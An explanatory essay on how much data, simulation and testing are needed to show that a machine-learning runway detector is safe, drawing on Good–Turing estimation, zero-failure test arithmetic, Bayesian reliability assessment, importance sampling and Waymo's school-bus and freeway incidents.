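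A required coverage score could even discourage developers from improving their lists. Suppose the invented developer has covered all 1,056 pairs and then adds a thirteenth attribute, the type of ground around the runway, with four values, which raises the total to 1,248 pairs. If every recorded airport is surrounded by grass, the recordings cover only 48 of the 192 new pairs, and the score drops from 100% to 88%. The safety case looks worse, although the data haven't changed and the developer now knows more about them. An authority that sets a minimum score should also review the list and compare it with the lists for similar products.

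The developer can also test the list by holding back all the recordings from a few airports. If the detector does much worse there, even though the training data cover every listed combination found at those airports, something missing from the list probably matters. The developer can then look for what the failures have in common and add it to the list. If the detector does equally well, that is some evidence that the list is complete, but a few airports may not include the missing conditions. The developer would still need to estimate how often the aircraft will encounter something that none of the recordings contain.

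## Estimating how much the data has not yet shown

A developer can estimate how often conditions missing from a set of recordings will turn up, even without knowing what those conditions are. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while trying to break the German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. Their method uses the rarest observations in the data to estimate the missing mass, the total probability of everything the data don't contain.

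### Counting the kinds seen once

Suppose the invented developer sorts the 10,000 recorded landings by kind of condition and finds that 40 kinds appear exactly once. The last landing was of a kind not seen before only if it was one of those 40 landings. If the landings are in random order, the chance of that is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%, and the next landing should have nearly the same chance of being of a new kind.

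The algebra gives the same answer. A kind that makes up a share p of all landings is absent from n recordings with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected missing mass is

Σ p(1 − p)^n

The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is

Σ np(1 − p)^(n−1)

Dividing this second sum by n gives the expected missing mass after n − 1 landings. This leads to the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next landing is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of landings

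On average, the estimate equals the missing mass before the last landing was added, so it is slightly too high. This bias falls as 1/n, where n is the number of landings (*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, 2017). With 10,000 landings, it is at most about 0.004 percentage points.

Random variation in the sample matters more. If another ten kinds appear exactly twice, the standard error of the estimate is about √(40 + 2 × 10) / 10,000, or 0.08 percentage points, so the true chance of a new kind could plausibly be between 0.25% and 0.55%.

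If the detector makes a dangerous error in 5% of landings of a new kind, those landings alone produce

0.4% × 5% = 2 dangerous errors in 10,000 landings

This is twice the target, however well the detector does in familiar conditions. It would miss the target even at the bottom of the plausible range. Even if it never failed in familiar conditions, it could fail in at most 2.5% of the new kinds and still meet the target.

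The developer can test the assumed 5% by training copies of the detector, each without some of the 40 one-off landings, and testing each copy on the landings left out of its training. Five copies, each trained without a different eight landings, would cover all 40. But even if the copies made no dangerous errors on any of the 40 landings, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 7% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 2.5% would take about 120 such landings, three times as many as the developer has.

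### What counts as a new kind

The estimate depends on how finely the developer defines a kind. If the only kinds are clear, cloudy and rainy, each appears many times and the estimate is zero. If a kind is a combination of twelve attributes with four possible values each, there are almost 17 million kinds. Nearly every landing could then be unique, and the estimate could approach 100%.

The error rate also depends on how kinds of landing are defined. If the kinds are very fine, most landings of a new kind differ only trivially from old ones, and the detector should handle them. If they are very coarse, a landing that is new in a dangerous way can be counted as a familiar kind. The developer therefore has to use the same definition for the 0.4% and the 5%, and choose it before counting.

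Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh's *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extended the method to conditions that appear only a few times in a dataset. They applied it to wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking. When they split 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, sensor tilt and intensity, more of the data fell into categories with too few examples. With an even finer split, categories with fewer than five examples made up about 95% of the total probability.

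They found about 95% again in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and took this as a sign that the method works across fields. The match is weak evidence for that, because a small sample sorted into many categories will give a high figure in almost any field. They also calculated the probabilities from observed frequencies, which give a category that never appeared a probability of zero. Their figure therefore leaves out conditions absent from the sample, whose total probability Good–Turing estimates.

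The estimate also assumes that observations are independent. One of the sensor datasets came from two people, and Pal and colleagues cut it into five-second windows that each overlapped the next by half. Landings can be just as closely related. If twelve of the invented developer's aircraft land in smoke from the same wildfire, smoke appears twelve times and is not counted among the kinds seen only once, although the developer has seen only one fire, so the estimate will be too low. Counting the fire as a single event would be better.

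To estimate how many new kinds of condition a new airport will bring, the developer can apply the method to airports instead of landings. If 30 kinds each appeared at only one of its 20 airports, it should expect about 30/20 = 1.5 new kinds at the next one. This assumes that the 20 airports are a random sample of those the aircraft will use, which they probably aren't if the developer chose the nearest ones.

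The estimate also holds only if conditions stay the same after the recordings end. If airports then start fitting a new type of runway light, the chance of meeting something absent from the recordings rises, and the old data won't reflect the increase.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can estimate the missing mass reliably for every possible distribution, even with independent landings and an unchanging world. Any estimate therefore needs some assumption about the rare kinds. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the Good–Turing estimate closely tracked the truth on two artificial distributions, but each had only 100 kinds. An estimate of zero warrants particular caution, because a kind that occurs once in 10,000 landings may well be absent from the developer's recordings, and an absent kind does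 not affect the count.

### Collecting every scenario

Researchers in automated driving have asked how many recordings they need before they have probably seen every kind of scenario. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who receives coupons at random and wants a full set.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hauer and colleagues applied the coupon collector's problem to traffic. Hauer's team started with the known categories and their frequencies, then added an imaginary category with a chosen probability. They simulated random draws until every category had appeared, and repeated this many times to estimate how many recordings are needed to see every category with, say, 95% confidence. A dataset with at least that many recordings counts as complete.

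If a kind of landing has probability p, about 3/p recordings are needed for 95% confidence of seeing it at least once. The calculation is the same as for error-free test landings. A kind that occurs once in 10,000 landings needs about 30,000 recordings, and seeing all of 40 such kinds would take about 67,000. The hypothetical developer's 10,000 recordings are enough only for a kind that occurs at least once in about 3,300 landings.

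The weakness of the coupon collector's method is that the analyst chooses the probability of the imaginary category. Suppose 200 unseen kinds of landing each occur once in 50,000 landings. A check that assumes one missing kind, occurring once in 10,000 landings, isn't designed to find any of them, yet together they make up 0.4% of landings. Good–Turing estimates that total directly, so it is more useful for estimating a failure rate, while the coupon collector's method is better for planning how much data to record.

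De Gelder and colleagues described scenarios with tags and estimated a probability distribution over them to see how well the data covered the operational design domain. Roßberg and colleagues object that this relies heavily on experts and can't detect scenarios the tags don't describe, which is also the problem with coverage of listed attributes.

Roßberg's team trained a neural network to sort motorway traffic into categories so that they could depend less on experts. They varied the number of categories and report a trade-off between the quality of the categories and the amount of data needed to complete them. The network puts every scene into the most similar category it has, so it would put even a new kind of scene into an existing category.

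*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) points out that a list of scenarios may describe everything in the driving data while the data still lack much of what happens in the operational design domain. Better sorting can make the list more complete, but it can't supply what the data lack, and industry has no accepted solution to that problem. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners keep adding scenarios from road data and simulation but lack a reliable way to tell when they have enough.

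### Heavy tails and open worlds

Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that developers may never reach acceptable safety by finding surprises on the road and fixing them one at a time, because surprises may have a heavy-tailed distribution. In such a distribution, each kind of surprise is extremely rare, but there are so many kinds that surprises are fairly common overall.

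Suppose a detector encounters a surprise once in 1,000 landings, and the developer perfectly fixes each kind of surprise after it first appears. If there are ten kinds, each occurring once in 10,000 landings, then after 50,000 landings the developer will have fixed nearly all of them, and surprises will come only about once in 150,000 landings. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million landings, the developer will have fixed about 50, and surprises will still come about once in 1,000 landings.

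The Good–Turing count can distinguish these two cases. After 50,000 landings, the average number of kinds seen exactly once would be less than one in the first case and about 50 in the second.

Most real tails probably lie in between. Under a common power-law model, the missing mass shrinks in proportion to n^(α−1), and the share of recorded kinds that appear exactly once estimates α. If the invented developer has recorded 80 kinds and 40 of them appear once, α is about 0.5, and halving the missing mass takes four times as much data. The developer would need 40,000 landings to bring new kinds down to 0.2% of landings. Even then, a 5% error rate on those landings would account for the entire allowance of one dangerous error in 10,000. With an α of 0.8, halving the missing mass would take 32 times as much data.

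Koopman's argument depends on how heavy the tail is and how often new conditions cause failures. A good detector will handle many unseen conditions, but a developer who wants to rely on this has to demonstrate it, and collecting more data may not remove that need.

The National Academies reach a similar view through a different argument. They describe many applications as "open worlds", where a system will meet new objects, vehicles or diseases even inside its operational design domain. They conclude that the system must detect novelty and respond safely, and that its developer must keep collecting data on new things and retraining it.

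They also warn that novelty detection is never perfect, because a network may not have learned the features that distinguish a new object. This casts doubt on the 99% figure for the hypothetical runtime monitor. If the monitor catches only half of the dangerous errors in new kinds of landing, those landings alone produce misleading guidance once in 10,000 landings, which is 100 times the system's limit.

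### Waymo's crash record

Waymo provides the largest real-world test of how much driverless driving can show. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver in Atlanta, Austin, Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Waymo estimates the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars had roughly 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025.

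These numbers are too large to be luck, and they cover the harm that matters most. They are less informative about deaths, because at the current national rate, drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance. They also combine many versions of the software, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The cars and software keep changing, so today's system may differ from the one that drove many of those miles.

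### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, near children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. Given that mileage, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

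Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the fault first appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then classified some cars as blocking the bus, so they drove on to get out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and filed a recall in December.

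The incidents continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus, which shows why comparing the car with human drivers can make a real hazard look acceptable.

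On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the 2025 fix had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). The inquiry has not yet produced a finding.

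Waymo had already designed its software to avoid blocking stopped school buses, so a Good–Turing count would have included them among the conditions already seen. But the miles driven before the August release couldn't show how that release would behave.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars had 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that the company stopped using freeways and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. Sataua reports that freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

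On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

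Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but kept running on ordinary streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. The restriction was still in force in the latest reports, from 18 November.

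The crash record can be accurate and the order still justified. A crash rate counts only hazards that have led to a crash, but a car driving among construction workers is dangerous even if it misses them. Freeways probably account for a small part of the 271 million miles, and active closures for a tiny part of that, so the cars could do badly in closures without much effect on the average. To judge this risk, the department would need to know how many closures cars running the current software had encountered and how often they had entered one.

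The record is also a poor guide to diversity. The crash analysis covers five cities, while Waymo now operates in 15. "Construction zone" is a single label for closures with different cones, signs, lorries and lane layouts, so the cars can meet a new variation almost every day. Waymo knew from the spring incidents that these zones were a problem, but more miles and a software update didn't solve it. Even after recording a kind of situation, a developer has to test whether the current version can handle it.

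Waymo accepts, in its account of what it learned from 200 million miles, that finding every edge case on the road is impossible. It uses simulation to look for rare events before its cars encounter them.

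## Working out how many failure-free simulator hours are needed

A simulator lets a developer run thousands of landings without risking an aircraft. If the detector makes no dangerous error in any of them, the developer can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. The calculation assumes the simulator is realistic, so the developer has to establish that separately.

### The zero-failure rule

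If landings are independent and a detector makes a dangerous error in a share p of them, the chance that n in a row are clean is about e^(−pn), as in the earlier calculation for training data. The developer chooses a small probability α, such as 5%, and looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have exactly that chance. Setting e^(−pn) equal to α gives

p = ln(1/α) / n

If a detector completes n landings without a failure, its failure rate is below ln(1/α)/n with confidence 1 − α, because a detector with a higher failure rate would have less than an α chance of doing so. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the limit is roughly 3/n.

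Showing that the hypothetical detector meets its target takes 30,000 failure-free landings at 95% confidence, or 46,000 at 99%. If each simulated landing lasts six minutes, 30,000 landings take 3,000 simulator hours. That is 125 days on one simulator running continuously in real time, or 30 hours on 100 of them.

Simulator hours are not evidence in themselves. If each run started one minute before touchdown, the same 30,000 landings would take only 500 hours, although they would no longer test the earlier part of the approach. A minimum number of hours would give more credit for slower scenarios, so an authority should set a minimum number of landings instead.

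A confidence of 95% means that a detector that missed the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the detector has a 95% chance of meeting the target.

Good detectors can fail this test too. One that makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 landings, a tenth of the target rate, has a 26% chance of making at least one in 30,000 landings. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector would need a true error rate of about one in 285,000 landings.

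The developer can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows one failure. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about 47,000 landings, but the detector with a failure rate of one in 100,000 has a 92% chance of passing. Allowing two failures raises the requirement to about 63,000 landings.

The number of failure-free landings needed grows in proportion to the strictness of the target. Without its runtime monitor, the hypothetical detector would be allowed only one dangerous error per million landings, and showing that it meets this target would take three million failure-free landings. That is 300,000 simulator hours, or about 12 days on 1,000 simulators. The limit for catastrophic failures on large aeroplanes is one in a billion hours. Showing that this limit is met would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single simulator.

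### The case against testing for very low rates

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish the failure rates that aircraft software needs. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

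Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could extrapolate from the improvement they see as they fix bugs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended such trends for six programs until the predicted failure rate was low enough. Even if the trends had held, finding just the last bug would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

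Testing faster than real time helps only some systems. By one calculation, a system that receives one input a day could be tested in about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has far more inputs to get right during each mission. The tester also has to check each answer, which often takes longer than running the software.

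Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, they derived

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the failure-free time so far. After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion clean hours requires a billion clean hours first.

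By this reasoning, if the hypothetical detector completes 30,000 landings without a failure, it has an even chance of completing the next 30,000 without one. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each land 300 times a year would make 30,000 landings in its first year. The developer should therefore expect that the monitor may soon have to catch a real error, even after a successful test.

Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns from debugging. In their data from a command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total test time grew nearly twelvefold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them removes less risk.

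These arguments are strongest for targets near one failure in a billion hours, and they do not rule out a test of 30,000 landings. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who had attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini also acknowledge that cheaper computing has made much longer tests feasible. If 10,000 computers each ran a simulation 100 times faster than real time, they would complete three billion hours in about four months. But Littlewood and Strigini worry that confidence then depends more on how far the testing equipment and the program that checks the results can be trusted, because more runs don't remove a mistake in either.

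### RAND's mileages for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, is the best-known application of this arithmetic to machine learning. Kalra and Paddock used US accident rates for 2013, including 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three claims about their safety.

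| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cars' rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate is known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars' rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

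The 275 million miles come directly from the zero-failure rule. The second claim requires estimating the rate, which Kalra and Paddock calculated would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The 11 billion miles give an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 20%, and a smaller improvement would take more miles to detect.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to support the first claim about deaths, 400 years for the second and 500 for the third. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe through test driving alone before selling them.

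Waymo's 271 million driverless miles exceed every figure in the table for injuries and crashes, but fall just short of the smallest figure for deaths. Those miles also span more than one version of the software.

Small samples can also give misleading comparisons between cities. TechSpot reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found lower crash rates for Waymo than for human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo's rate was slightly higher in Austin, apparently because it had driven few miles there.

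### Reducing the burden with prior evidence

The zero-failure rule does not use anything the developer knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge by assigning a starting probability to each possible failure rate and updating those probabilities as results arrive. This gives a probability that the detector meets its target. However, when failures are rare, this result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate.

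Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". Many sets of starting probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the set that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied Bayesian inference to RAND's first question. They assumed 90% prior confidence that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers in terms of fatal accidents. To become 95% confident that the car was at least as safe as human drivers, an assessor would then need 69 million fatality-free miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, the assessor would need 476 million.

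The calculation is short when there are no failures. In the worst case, the assessor's confidence θ applies to a component that only just achieves the rate ε, and the remaining doubt to one that only just misses the required rate p. A much worse component would be less of a problem, because testing would soon expose it. After n clean trials,

odds of meeting the target = θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

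The same formula can be applied to the invented detector, with p at one dangerous error in 10,000 landings and ε at one in a million. To become 95% confident, the developer would need the following numbers of clean landings:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one in a million | Clean landings needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 75% | 19,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

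In the last row, the developer needs no test because the assessor already believed the conclusion. The method prevents the assessor from adding unstated assumptions, but it cannot correct an overconfident starting belief. The requirement also depends on ε. If the assessor were 90% confident only that the rate was at most one in 20,000, the requirement would double from 7,500 hours to about 15,000.

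A single failure can reverse the advantage of a strong prior belief. If the assessor has 90% prior confidence and assumes that no detector could fail less often than once in a billion landings, one failure raises the requirement from 7,500 landings to about 123,000, compared with 47,000 under the zero-failure rule extended to allow one failure. The conservative requirement is so high because an extremely good detector would almost never fail, so a failure is strong evidence that the detector is not extremely good.

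Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. Verifying such a subsystem would support a belief about the whole car but would provide little evidence about the neural network's error rate. For the invented detector, 2,000 error-free held-out landings would show only that the error rate is below about one in 670, which is far from one in a million.

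Experience with earlier products also provides limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that, for someone with no other knowledge, n successes in n similar projects give the next one an expected chance of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify a 90% chance of success, the developer would need eight similar detectors, all known to have achieved one error in a million landings, and few developers will have such a record.

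The least favourable starting probabilities also depend on which measure of reliability the assessor wants. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing those for one measure to assess another can give an optimistic answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives the worst case for the probability that software will run without failure in future. An assessor who wants the probability that the detector will run without failure in its first year of service would need that calculation, because the one above gives only the confidence that the failure rate is below a limit.

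### How nuclear engineers test protection software

Engineers already use statistical testing for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when conditions become unsafe. This software rarely has to act, so engineers measure its reliability as the probability of failure on demand. They test it with simulated demands drawn at random from the plant's operational profile.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain that such tests usually have to be failure-free. If the software fails, engineers take the system offline, fix it and begin again with a new sequence of demands. It is more plausible that the demands are independent if the system and its surroundings return to the same starting state between them. The invented developer could therefore reset the detector and the simulator before each landing.

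For rarely needed functions, the strictest level in IEC 61508 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at this level, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

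Some nuclear targets are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report a limit of one failure in ten million demands for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British power station, and one in a billion for the proposed UK EPR reactor. Showing by testing alone that these limits are met would take about 30 million failure-free demands for Sizewell B and three billion for the UK EPR.

Reactor software also has an advantage over neural networks because a protection program can be simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. Engineers can use evidence of that simplicity to support a strong prior belief that the program is fault-free. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, consider this unrealistic for machine learning because failures are too easy to find. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021),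 in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe testing based on an operational profile as established for conventional software but "still in its infancy" for learned components.

### Defining and detecting anomalies

The test plan has to turn the developer's definition of a dangerous error into exact numbers. For example, a landing might count as a dangerous error if the hypothetical detector reports the runway more than ten metres to one side of its true position for at least one second during the last mile.

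Dismissing even one failure after the test greatly changes the error rate that the test appears to support. If a test of 30,000 landings contains one dangerous error, it supports an upper limit of about one dangerous error in 6,300 landings at 95% confidence. Reclassifying that error as harmless would appear to lower the limit to one in 10,000. Someone who did not build the detector should therefore judge disputed cases, and the safety case should list all of them.

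The plan also has to state whether errors caught by the runtime monitor count. They do, because the target of one in 10,000 applies to the detector before the monitor intervenes. If the developer counted only errors that got past the monitor, 30,000 landings without such an error would show only that misleading guidance occurs less than once in 10,000 landings, while the system's limit is 100 times stricter, at one in a million.

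Some runs will end early because the simulator crashes. Discarding them may be reasonable, but the developer needs to set a rule for this in advance and should check whether the crashes have something in common. If the simulator tended to crash when rendering heavy rain, discarding those runs would remove difficult landings from the sample.

Nobody can watch 30,000 landings closely, so a program has to check them for anomalies. This is easier in a simulator than in real flight, because the simulator provides the runway's exact position. But the checking program can contain mistakes too. If it used the same faulty conversion from pixels to metres as the landing system, it could miss the resulting position errors.

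If the checker finds only a share d of dangerous errors, the number of landings needed at 95% confidence becomes

n ≈ 3 / (p × d)

If the checker finds only 80% of errors, the hypothetical requirement rises from 30,000 landings to about 37,500. The developer can estimate d, the fraction of errors the checker finds, by inserting known errors into recorded outputs. If the checker finds all of 100 such errors, the developer can be 95% confident that it finds at least 97% of errors of that kind. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of error that the developer didn't think to insert. If the checker can't detect some kind of error, running more landings won't reveal it.

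### Drawing the right landings

The zero-failure rule applies to a random sample of the landings the aircraft will make. Salako and Zhao state that the probability of generating a test case must equal its probability in operation.

A simulator test with too many easy landings can miss a serious weakness. Suppose a tenth of real landings have a low sun, and a detector makes a dangerous error in one in 200 of those and in no others. Its real failure rate is one in 2,000, five times the target. If a tenth of the simulated landings also had a low sun, the detector would have about a one in three million chance of completing 30,000 of them without a dangerous error. If only 1% had a low sun, that chance would be 22%.

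A developer who deliberately includes more difficult landings has to weight the results by the operational profile. Otherwise, the number of failure-free landings reflects the simulator's mix of conditions instead of the aircraft's.

Repeating runs can also inflate the count. The hypothetical developer could run each of the 300 simulated landings 100 times to reach 30,000 runs. If the repeats were identical, they would provide no more evidence than the original 300 landings, which support a limit of only one dangerous error in 100. Slightly varying the wind or brightness between runs would add evidence, but perhaps not much. If the correlation between runs of the same landing were 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 2,750, and the limit would be roughly one in 920.

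Salako and Zhao studied what happens when an assessor only suspects that tests are related. They used a model in which the chance of failure can depend on whether the previous test failed. In the most extreme case, all the tests succeed or fail together, so the other 29,999 tests add no information after the first.

This possibility can make a very long clean record less convincing. In one of their examples, an assessor starts with 75% confidence that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. Clean tests first raise the assessor's confidence in that claim but eventually lower it, because after enough of them the assessor must consider that the tests may be too easy or the checker may be missing failures. A few isolated failures can even leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence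 that the tests don't all succeed or fail together.

Confidence avoids this decline if the software might be perfect, but it can still reach a limit. In Salako and Zhao's reactor example, the assessor starts out 70% confident that the software has no faults. By their formula, a 10% prior suspicion that the tests are positively related would limit final confidence to about 87.5%, however many tests the software passed. The assessor could exceed that limit only with another kind of evidence, such as an independent review of the test cases and the checker.

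### Stopping rules and fixes

The developer also has to decide in advance when the test will end. Suppose the plan is 30,000 landings without a failure, but after one failure the developer extends the test to 47,000 landings and accepts the detector if there are no more. A detector with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 landings now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. The developer can choose either test beforehand, but can't switch from one to the other after a failure and still claim 95% confidence.

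Restarting after every failure is worse, because the same detector, unchanged, would have a better than even chance of passing at least one of the first 14 tests of 30,000 landings. The safety case should therefore report every test, including abandoned ones. An authority could ask the developer to register the plan before the first run, so that nobody can quietly omit a failed attempt.

If the developer does fix the detector, the earlier landings are evidence about the old version. They can't safely be counted towards the new one, even though it should be better. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. Waymo's school-bus fault, for instance, first appeared in a routine software release.

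Conservative Bayesian inference can give a new version limited credit for the old version's results. In Zhao and colleagues' road example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. That is more than twice what the old version needed, because the assessor has no separate reason to believe that the new version meets the original engineering goal.

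The developer should rerun the landing that revealed the fault to see whether the fix worked, but that run can't count towards the new total because the developer chose it knowing what had gone wrong. The other landings from the old test can't count either if the developer studied them while making the fix. Under the zero-failure rule, a detector that fails on landing 29,000 and is then fixed needs another 30,000 failure-free landings, all newly drawn from the operational profile.

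## Aiming the simulation at rare failures

A detector that makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 landings gives a tester very little to study, because 9,999 of every 10,000 simulated landings go well. Under the zero-failure rule, a clean run supports an upper limit on the error rate, but measuring the rate itself takes failures. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of independent landings, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is about

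1 / √(np)

Getting this down to 10% takes about 100 failures. If the invented detector just meets its target, that means a million landings, or 100,000 simulator hours at six minutes per landing. The developer can reach the same precision with far fewer runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and correcting for this afterwards.

### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability of landing x in real use, and let f(x) be 1 if the detector makes a dangerous error in that landing and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

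p = Σ P(x) × f(x)

Now suppose the simulator draws landings with different probabilities, q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The landing's weight, P(x)/q(x), is how much more or less common the landing is in real use than in the test. In importance sampling, the developer runs n landings drawn from q, adds up the weights of those that fail and divides by n.

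Take the earlier condition that occurs in one landing in 5,000 and makes the invented detector fail half the time. If the simulator includes it in one landing in five, 1,000 times as often as in real use, a tenth of the runs fail and each failure has a weight of 1/1,000. In 900 runs, the developer can expect about 90 failures:

(90 × 1/1,000) / 900 = 1 in 10,000

The variance of a single run's result is 0.1 × 0.001² − 0.0001², or 9 × 10⁻⁸, so the standard deviation is 0.0003, three times the failure rate. Averaging 900 runs divides this by 30, giving a standard error of 10% of the rate. So 900 landings, or 90 simulator hours, give the same precision as a million ordinary landings.

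This example is idealized because the developer already knows where the failures are. The best scheme would draw only landings that fail, in proportion to how often they occur. Every run would then have the same weight, the failure probability p, so a single run would give the exact answer. But Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that this distribution is what the tester is trying to find.

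### A confident wrong answer

Suppose the invented detector also has a weakness that the developer doesn't know about. In one landing in 1,000, haze hangs over a pale concrete runway, and the detector fails in half of those landings. Its true failure rate is now six in 10,000.

The developer's scheme still draws ordinary landings in four-fifths of its runs. On average, 900 runs contain 0.36 failures in haze, so there is a 70% chance that they contain none. In that case, the developer would report a failure rate of about one in 10,000, give or take 10%, when the true rate is six times higher.

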